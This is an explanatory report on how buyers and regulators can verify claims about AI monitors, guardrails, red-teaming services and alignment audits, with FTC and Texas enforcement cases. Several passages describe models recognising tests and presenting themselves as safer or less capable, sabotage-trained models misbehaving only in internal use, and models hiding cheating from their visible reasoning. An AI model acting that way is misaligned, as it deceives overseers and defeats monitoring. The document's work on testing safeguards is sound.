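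A product can also find most of the planted faults for the wrong reason. Some monitors use activation probes, which are simple calculations that score a model's activations for something like deception or rule-breaking. Others use guard models, which classify text. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether both kinds check a case against a written rule.

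Researchers measured how often a detector gives a higher risk score to a case that breaks a rule than to one that complies. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Their own probe scored 0.952 on cases from 20 areas of regulation. It scored 0.955 when they deleted the rule and fitted the probe again, and it did just as well with a rule from an unrelated area. A detector fitted to tell good film reviews from bad ones scored 0.914 on the same cases. The probe had apparently learned to detect whether a case sounds bad, which is usually enough to guess whether it breaks the rule.

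The researchers then built a test in which that guess doesn't work. Each set has two rules and two situations, as in this example for an airline's passenger records:

| | Airline kept the records for 400 days | Airline kept the records for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: delete records within 90 days | Violation | Compliant |
| Rule: keep records for at least 90 days | Compliant | Violation |

The test had 200 sets of cases in which a detector has to combine the rule and the situation, because neither is enough to determine the answer alone. Latent Policy Guard, a guard model that customers can give their own rules, had scored 0.943 on the ordinary cases but scored 0.535 on the new test, barely better than guessing.

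In a related test, the researchers replaced the rule that a case had broken with one that allowed the same conduct. Latent Policy Guard changed its verdict only 7.1% of the time, although it correctly cited the relevant rule's position in more than 90% of cases. A customer who saw those citations would reasonably think the guard was applying the rule.

The results are less damning for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which are not built to receive a customer's rule and so had little chance of passing. A general model scored 0.507 when it had to answer in one word and 0.849 when it could reason step by step. This shows that the task is possible, but it doesn't prove that every monitor needs to reason, because the researchers tested step-by-step reasoning on only 40 of the sets and it took more computing.

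Buyers can easily copy this test. The airline could take 20 refund jobs, reverse the relevant rule in the monitor's settings and run them again. If the alerts don't change, the monitor isn't enforcing the airline's policy, whatever its detection rate. It could still flag suspicious jobs for a person to check.

### Judging red-teaming services

Red-teaming services range from consultants to fully automatic tools. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* is a guide to choosing between them, covering both simple chatbots and agents that use tools. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* summarises its good and bad signs:

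| Good signs | Bad signs |
|---|---|
| Tests over several messages that the customer can reproduce | A stock collection of jailbreaks presented as original work |
| Custom tests that lead to new findings | Promises of "one-click" testing or complete coverage |
| People confirm the most serious findings | Severity scores without an explanation of the calculation |
| Tests of systems that remember earlier sessions | Tests of the model's answers only, ignoring its tool calls |
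| Reports that explain what each fault means for the business | |

OWASP also advises buyers to ask for specific measurements, such as the share of attacks that get past a guardrail or the rate of unsafe tool calls. Providers should keep logs detailed enough to replay an attack step by step, and tell the customer how long they keep its data and who else receives it.

These criteria help buyers shorten a list of providers. In one phone call, a buyer can rule out a firm that tests only what the airline's assistant writes and not whether it can send money. But the criteria don't replace a test, because most of them, like other process claims, describe how a provider works.

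Automatic tools need a further check, because many use an AI model to decide whether an attack succeeded. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 23 red-teaming tools, 18 of which could test a system directly. More than half of those 18 used AI scorers. None explicitly supported human scoring, and CSET found nothing in the documentation about how reliable the AI scores were.

Scoring errors matter most when few attacks succeed. Suppose a tool sends 1,000 attacks and ten succeed. A scorer that recognises nine of them but also counts 3% of the failures as successes will report 39 successes, about four times the true number. A scorer that misses half of the real successes but makes no other mistakes will report five. Before relying on the reported rate, the airline should have someone read all the reported successes and a random sample of the reported failures.

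### Giving two providers the same system

If the airline has shortlisted two red-teaming providers, it can give both the same system with planted faults. Many serious faults are in the software around the model, so the airline doesn't need to train a model for this. Its developers could remove the refund limit from one of several payment tools, let the assistant read bookings it doesn't need, or bring back a fault they fixed last year. An old fault is especially useful because it was a real mistake.

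Suppose the airline makes 12 copies of the assistant with invented customers. It plants one fault in each of eight copies and none in the other four. Both providers get fresh copies, the same access and ten working days. Before they start, the airline writes down what counts as finding a fault, for example a description that lets the airline's developers reproduce the fault. Someone who doesn't know which provider wrote which report then compares the findings with the list of planted faults.

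| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found, of 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Real faults the airline didn't know about | 10 | 8 |
| Reports that turned out to be false | 4 | 60 |

Provider B found one more planted fault than Provider A, but with only eight faults, that difference could easily be due to chance. The difference in false reports is clearer. If a developer needs two hours to check each one, Provider B's would take 120 hours and Provider A's would take eight.

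The unexpected faults also help to estimate how many remain undiscovered. Suppose Provider A found ten, Provider B found eight, and five appear in both reports. B therefore found half of A's faults. If B finds about half of all such faults, the total is roughly 16. The two providers together found 13 different faults, so about three remain. This estimate assumes that the providers search independently and that all the faults are about equally hard to find. Providers that use the same tools tend to miss the same faults, and the true number is then higher than the estimate.

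The airline should tell both providers that the test system may contain planted faults, and get their written agreement. It shouldn't reuse those faults with a provider that has seen the answers. Alignment auditors are harder to compare this way because planting a habit in a model requires training it. But Sheshadri and colleagues have released models with planted habits, so a buyer can ask an auditor to examine several alongside unaltered ones. An auditor may have already studied the released models, so a regulator or a large buyer should have new ones made.

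### Why old test results expire

A clean test result is weaker evidence if the model recognised the test, because the model may behave differently with real customers. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that researchers at OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic have found that leading models distinguish tests from real use with high reliability. Some also reason about how to respond, and present themselves as safer or less capable than they are.

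This affects alignment audits and red teaming most, since both depend on how the model behaves while someone examines it. It matters less for a monitor tested on recordings, because the model has already acted. But the recordings may not resemble what a newer model would do.

Auditors can practise on models with this problem. Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage its work, for example by deleting data, and used them in a blind audit. The models generally sabotaged work only when Anthropic's staff used them internally. An auditor who tested such a model only as an ordinary customer would probably see nothing wrong. This is another reason for the airline to give its auditors a realistic copy of the whole system.

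Many monitors read the model's visible reasoning, the text it writes while working out what to do. This is useful because a plan to cheat may appear there before the model acts, but it is becoming less reliable. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in AISI's tests, models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning. Asking them afterwards didn't help much either, since they said the action was wrong less than half the time.

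In December 2026, AISI published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, in which Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents. Many of these properties are weakening in the newest models, some faster than the researchers expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives two likely reasons. Better basic training lets models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, and later training can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI's researchers call these imperfect measures, but expect visible reasoning to become harder to monitor as models get more intelligent.

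A monitor can therefore get worse even if the vendor doesn't change it. Suppose it catches 95% of harmful jobs when the model's reasoning reveals the problem and 60% when only the model's actions do. If the reasoning reveals the problem in 90% of harmful jobs, the monitor catches 91.5% overall. If the airline switches to a newer model whose reasoning reveals the problem in only half of them, the same monitor catches 77.5%.

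A monitor's detection rate applies only to the model it was watching during the test. The vendor should name that model, and the buyer should repeat the test whenever it changes models. The buyer should also run the monitor once with the model's reasoning removed from the recordings, to see how much protection would remain if that reasoning stopped being informative.

### Which alignment claims can buyers test?

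Buyers can now test a claim if it specifies the faults, the kind of system and the conditions of the search:

| Claim | Can a buyer test it now? |
|---|---|
| "Our monitor catches unauthorised refunds before the payment leaves." | Yes, with altered recordings and a running copy |
| "Our monitor enforces your written policy." | Yes, by reversing the policy and repeating the test |
| "Our red team finds most serious faults in assistants like yours." | Partly, for the kinds of fault the buyer can plant |
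| "Our audit finds hidden behaviours in AI models." | Partly, for planted behaviours in models similar to those in the test |
| "This model will behave as well in use as it did in our tests." | No, although misbehaviour in use can disprove it |
| "This model has no hidden goals." | No |

The last two claims are much harder to test because they concern everything the model might do. AISI similarly distinguishes ordinary tests, which measure what a model can do, from alignment tests, which have to find out whether the model will misbehave when it gets the chance. No finite set of tests covers every such chance, and nobody has a verified set of leading models with hidden goals that arose naturally on which to measure auditors' detection rates. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) acknowledges that even the limits of current monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

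Auditors looking for hidden goals can report their search together with a measure of how well they find such goals, so that a buyer can check every part of the claim. For example, an auditor could write, "We found no hidden goals in this version after 200 hours with full access. In a blind test under the same conditions, our team found 9 of 12 planted goals and wrongly flagged 1 of 12 clean models."

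## What can regulators require, and how have they dealt with false claims?

Few buyers have time to run all of these tests, and most can't force a vendor to show its own results, but regulators can. In the United States, regulators have mainly used advertising law, which already covers AI products.

The central rule is substantiation, a company's legal duty to have adequate evidence for an advertising claim when it makes the claim. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, set out this duty in a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn lotion. The evidence a company needs depends on factors such as how much harm a false claim could do, what a test would cost and what experts in the field would expect. The FTC can act against a company that lacked adequate evidence when it made a claim, without having to prove that the claim is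 false.

### Workado's 98% accuracy claim

The company Workado sold a tool that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy and said the tool was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other material. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built nor trained the model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They had put it online for free, along with their test results. Workado took the 98.3% figure from their results on academic text and did no tests of its own, although its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain writing.

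The students had also tested other kinds of text:

| Text | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | Accuracy | 98.3% |
| Non-academic, by people and AI | Accuracy (best result) | 74.5% |
| Non-academic, by AI only | Detection rate | 53.2% |

When the FTC announced its case against Workado in April 2025, it gave the tool's accuracy on general text as 53%, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the detection rate, the share of AI-written texts the tool caught. The comparable accuracy figures are 98.3% and 74.5%. If both non-academic figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the tool wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human ones, whereas a coin toss would have flagged half. The FTC mixed up two measures, but its case against Workado's misleading figure was still sound.

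The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 bars Workado for 20 years from making claims about how well its products detect AI-generated content unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". This means evidence that qualified people produced objectively, with methods their profession accepts. Workado must have sufficiently recent evidence each time it repeats a claim. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* interprets this as a duty to retest every time. The wording seems less strict, but a two-year-old test would probably not be enough when the AI models that write the text have since changed.

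Workado also had to tell its customers about the settlement. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid no fine, though each later violation could cost it up to $53,088. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, and one also wanted Workado to publish the detector's performance. The FTC declined, saying the order already protected consumers. Workado can therefore comply by testing the product itself or by no longer advertising a performance figure.

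### Evolv's scanners

Evolv Technologies sells AI-based scanners for detecting weapons on people entering schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024 the FTC accused it of falsely claiming that the scanners detected all weapons, ignored harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. After school officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

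Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, described the same trade-off. According to the complaint, the scanners failed to reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and at higher settings up to half of the harmless cases set off an alarm. Evolv might have been able to support either half of its claim at some setting, but it needed evidence for both at the same setting. The settlement, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), requires evidence for claims about detecting weapons, ignoring harmless items, and doing both at once.

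Some schools also got 60 days to cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The settlement excluded schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before signing, presumably because they had already seen how the scanners performed. A buyer who runs a trial before signing may therefore get less help from a regulator, which is another reason to write the trial results into the contract.

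Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the case but argued that the FTC had no power to let customers out of their contracts. In 2021 the Supreme Court had unanimously ruled that the FTC couldn't use the same part of the law to win refunds. Ferguson disagreed with Holyoak. No court had to decide the question because Evolv had agreed to the terms.

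Many customers didn't want to leave Evolv, as the title of Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* suggests. Some Utah schools regard the scanners as a deterrent, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. Deterrence is a reasonable argument for a scanner, since a student can't easily find out what it misses. It is a much weaker argument for a guardrail, because attackers can try one message after another at little risk.

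### Pieces Technologies' hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, and at least four large Texas hospitals gave it patient data. The state's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and settled with the company in September 2024.

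WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) describes the terms of the settlement with Pieces. For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a measurement of its AI's output, it must either explain what the measurement means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about known limitations, what kinds of data and models it used for training, and misuses that could make errors more likely.

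A tester would need to check about 300,000 independent cases and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. If a doctor took five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, the test would take 25,000 hours. A company could get a similar-looking figure with much less work by counting sentences instead of summaries, letting software do the checking, or defining "severe" narrowly. Hospitals can't judge the figure without knowing whether the company did any of these.

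Pieces denied any wrongdoing. In The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, it said that its rate was accurate and that the industry had no common system for classifying such errors. The second point is fair, but without a common system, it is more important for the company to explain its own. The auditor option is the weak part of the settlement, because a hospital could get a favourable conclusion from an auditor that Pieces chose and no explanation of the rate. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), but Pieces paid nothing.

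### Has the FTC retreated?

In 2024 the FTC banned Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, from offering a service for generating customer reviews, because users could post fake ones. In July 2025 the White House told the FTC to review orders that unduly burdened AI innovation, and that December the FTC cancelled the Rytr order. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC argues that a tool with legitimate uses isn't illegal just because someone might commit fraud with it. The FTC also promises to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do.

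The retreat should therefore make little difference to a guardrail vendor that exaggerates its detection rate. It may matter more to sellers of automated red-teaming tools, which criminals can use too.

The FTC has kept bringing cases about false claims. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes several, which show that the agency also protects business customers. Cox Media Group and two other firms told advertisers that an AI service called "Active Listening" could target people based on conversations their devices had picked up. The FTC alleged that the service didn't listen to anyone and only resold email lists. In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring the three firms to pay $930,000 in total. In another case, Air AI allegedly misled small businesses about what its products could do and how much the businesses would earn.

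Most of these cases didn't require careful measurement, because the service didn't do what the seller described or buyers never earned the promised income. Workado is a better precedent for guardrails, where disputes are usually about error rates. None of the cases involved AI safety tooling.

In July 2026 the FTC also proposed a policy statement on accuracy. As DiResta explains, a wrong answer from an AI system wouldn't by itself break the law, but misrepresenting how often the system is wrong could. In the draft, the FTC warns companies that alter a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. If the FTC adopts the statement, a company whose output filter rewrites answers to comply with those laws may have to disclose this prominently.

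The FTC's largest current investigation concerns AI developers. In October 2026, International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that the agency had sent both companies subpoenas of more than 50 pages after a series of safety incidents. The agency asked for marketing materials and internal documents, which would let it compare what the companies told the public with what their staff knew.

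### A guardrail advertised as "99% effective"

If a vendor advertises its guardrail as "99% effective", a regulator would first ask what a reasonable buyer understands by that. Most buyers would probably expect the guardrail to stop 99% of attacks in ordinary use without blocking many honest customers. The vendor would then need evidence for both, even if it meant only the detection rate.

The Workado order lists the records the company has to keep about its tests. A regulator could ask a guardrail vendor for the same ones:

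| Record | What it would reveal about "99% effective" |
|---|---|
| Test plan and reasons for choosing the measures | Whether 99% is a detection rate, an accuracy or something else |
| Test data, their sources and the mix of cases | Whether the attacks resemble those the vendor says it stops |
| Steps to keep training and test data apart | Whether the test set was held out |
| Reasons why the data suit the expected use | Why a result on public jailbreaks should apply to a bank's emails |
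| Statistical analysis, including counts of right and wrong verdicts | How many attacks and false alarms are behind the percentage |
| Evidence that contradicts the claim | Bad results from other testers and complaints from customers |

The last row could be the most useful. The order requires Workado's evidence to be sufficient in light of all the relevant and reliable evidence, so a vendor in its position couldn't rely on its own 99% figure and ignore an outside test that measured 80%. It would have to explain the difference, for example by showing that the outside test used a wrong setting.

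Sample size also limits what a vendor can claim. If a guardrail blocks 990 of 1,000 independent attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its block rate is about 98.2% to 99.5%. That result supports "blocked 99% in our test" but not "blocks at least 99%". Neither statement covers attackers who adapt to the guardrail, so the advertisement would have to make clear that the vendor tested a fixed set of attacks.

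The words "up to", as in AWS's "up to 99% accuracy", may not protect a vendor much. In 2012 the FTC settled with five sellers of replacement windows over claims about energy savings. Those that advertised savings "up to" some figure had to be able to show that nearly all customers were likely to reach it.

The duty to substantiate claims has two large gaps. Vendors must hold the evidence but don't have to show it to customers, so a buyer can't tell whether CrowdStrike's 99% detection figure is substantiated. Vendors can also avoid the duty by being vague, because courts treat a phrase like "industry-leading protection" as a boast that nobody takes literally. Strict enforcement against numerical claims could therefore lead vendors to publish fewer of them.

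### Six ways to regulate the claims

Punishing deception after the fact places almost no burden on honest vendors, but it is slow. Workado's claims were online from at least November 2022 to June 2024, and the final order came 14 months later. It is also a weak deterrent, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence, and some defendants can't pay. Air AI's settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but its operators will pay $50,000, CFO Dive reported.

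Governments can also use their own **purchasing rules**, such as the FIPS 140 requirement for encryption. Another example is M-25-22, a 2025 memo from the White House budget office that tells US agencies to test AI systems before buying them, where practicable. Such rules require no new power over private companies, but they require testing and reduce the choice of suppliers. They are likely to fail when an official accepts an irrelevant certificate to satisfy the rule. Pilots can work better. After one trial of Evolv's scanners, the Legal Aid Society called the programme "objectively a failure" because of its false positives, according to StateScoop. Other buyers benefit only if the agency publishes its results.

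Requiring vendors to publish test results would deal with those who say nothing. The FTC already does this for home insulation. Its R-value rule, which dates from 1979, requires manufacturers to measure how well their insulation resists heat flow, using specified methods, and to give buyers the result. Each manufacturer pays for its tests, and the FTC has to keep the methods up to date. Insulation is easier to test than guardrails because heat doesn't adapt to the product, as attackers do. If a regulator prescribed a fixed set of attacks for guardrails, vendors would tune their products to it, and the published rates would soon overstate the protection buyers get.

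**Licensed testers** would help buyers who can't tell a good laboratory from a bad one. Since 2022, companies that sell penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a computer system) in Singapore have needed a licence. It costs about 1,000 Singapore dollars for two years, and a company must show that the people running it are fit and proper. This requirement may keep out dishonest testers, but an honest tester that finds few faults can still keep its licence. A licence for guardrail testers could require them to pass a blind test with planted faults. The Gujarat audit trial suggests that licensing would work better still if vendors couldn't choose their tester.

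Approval before sale is the strictest option. In the United States, the riskiest medical devices need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the standard application fee alone is more than $500,000. That may be worth paying for a pacemaker whose design stays the same for years. But a guardrail needs frequent updates, and customers would be stuck with a known weakness while the regulator examined the fix. The FDA has partly solved this problem for devices that contain AI by letting manufacturers get planned changes, and the methods for testing them, approved in advance. The EU's conformity assessment is cheaper because most providers do it themselves, but that makes it weaker evidence.

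Liability makes the vendor pay when its product causes harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, and member states have to apply it from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Vendors will have to pay for insurance and legal advice as a result. However, the directive compensates only individuals, and only for certain losses, such as injury and damaged property. An airline that paid out fraudulent refunds couldn't claim under the directive. It would have to rely on its contract with the vendor, which may cap the vendor's liability, and prove that a better guardrail would have stopped the attack.

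For guardrails, mandatory publication seems the most useful addition to current law, as long as independent testers keep supplying new test cases. If the FTC required publication through a formal rule like the one for insulation, it could also seek fines for a first violation.

### Outside examiners at AI companies

In late 2026, several AI companies agreed to much closer outside scrutiny than guardrail vendors get. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). This follows the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January, so the first auditors may start work before those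 standards are set.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six staff at METR, an outside evaluator, have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

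These people examine the companies that develop AI models, not the vendors of guardrails. Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI also make guardrails, but the accord's auditors examine the companies' internal controls. The nearest thing to a test of safety tooling is METR's red teaming of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, which METR lists among its work. Anthropic may learn a lot about its monitors from this, but the airline can't use it to judge a product it could buy.

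Several of the terms would still be useful in a contract between a guardrail vendor and a tester:

| Term | At the AI companies | For a guardrail vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Right to publish | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports | Should apply in full, including to bad results |
| Redactions | Narrow ones at Anthropic, confidential information at OpenAI | Reasonable for attack details and customer data, but not for error rates |
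| Delay | OpenAI can ask for one | Reasonable if the contract sets a limit, such as 90 days to fix a flaw |
| Scope | OpenAI agrees it with each assessor | Reasonable if the report states what the tester left out |
| Access | Similar to an employee's for METR at Anthropic | Unnecessary for measuring error rates, but useful for checking the training data and the vendor's unpublished tests |

A small vendor could also use a methodology review, one of three kinds of outside testing described in OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The reviewer checks how a company measures something without repeating the whole measurement. A reviewer might need only a few days to discover that a vendor had tested its guardrail on the same data used to train it.

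Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access but not the same authority, because a bank can't refuse to have examiners. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) points out that testing of AI models still depends on the companies' voluntary cooperation. METR also writes that AI companies have given it access and tokens (free use of their models) for its work. That is hard to avoid when only the company can provide the model, but an evaluator that needs access next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. Someone testing a guardrail can avoid most of this dependence by buying the product like any other customer, if the licence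 allows testing.

### Objections to stricter rules

Critics of regulation worry that a rule would make a weak test permanent. The risk is serious, since a law that prescribed the best collection of attacks from 2024 would be nearly useless today. The Workado order avoids this by naming no test and referring to the standards generally accepted in the field, which can improve without a new law. But this leaves vendors unsure how much evidence is enough. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing. A rule could reduce the uncertainty by specifying what vendors must report, such as both error rates, the version and the settings, and letting testers choose the cases.

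Compliance costs also favour large firms. A $500,000 fee is trivial for Palo Alto Networks but could bankrupt a start-up, which is a strong argument against requiring approval before sale. The argument is weaker against requiring publication, because vendors could share the cost of a test. If 20 vendors shared a test that cost $400,000 to prepare, each would pay $20,000, and a regulator could charge small firms less, as the FDA does. Current law arguably favours large firms too, because buyers who can't compare products tend to choose a familiar name.

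Free guardrails need separate treatment, because their makers may have no income from them. The Workado case suggests that the duty to have evidence should fall on whoever uses a claim to sell something. The students had published their results, including the bad ones, and Workado turned one result into an advertisement.

The shortage of testers is harder to answer. METR is already working with Anthropic and OpenAI, and six companies are supposed to hire auditors by the end of the month. Requiring experts to examine every guardrail would probably lead to long delays or careless examinations.

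But measuring a guardrail's error rates takes less specialised skill than looking for hidden goals in a model, and laboratories such as NSS Labs and SecureIQLab already have methods for it. A regulator could also require all vendors to keep their evidence and have a laboratory check only a random sample of claims each year. If it checked one claim in ten, though, a vendor that expected to gain $100,000 from an exaggeration would have a financial reason to stop only if the penalty was above $1 million. A small vendor might be unable to pay that, as Air AI was, so publishing the failed check might deter it better than a fine.
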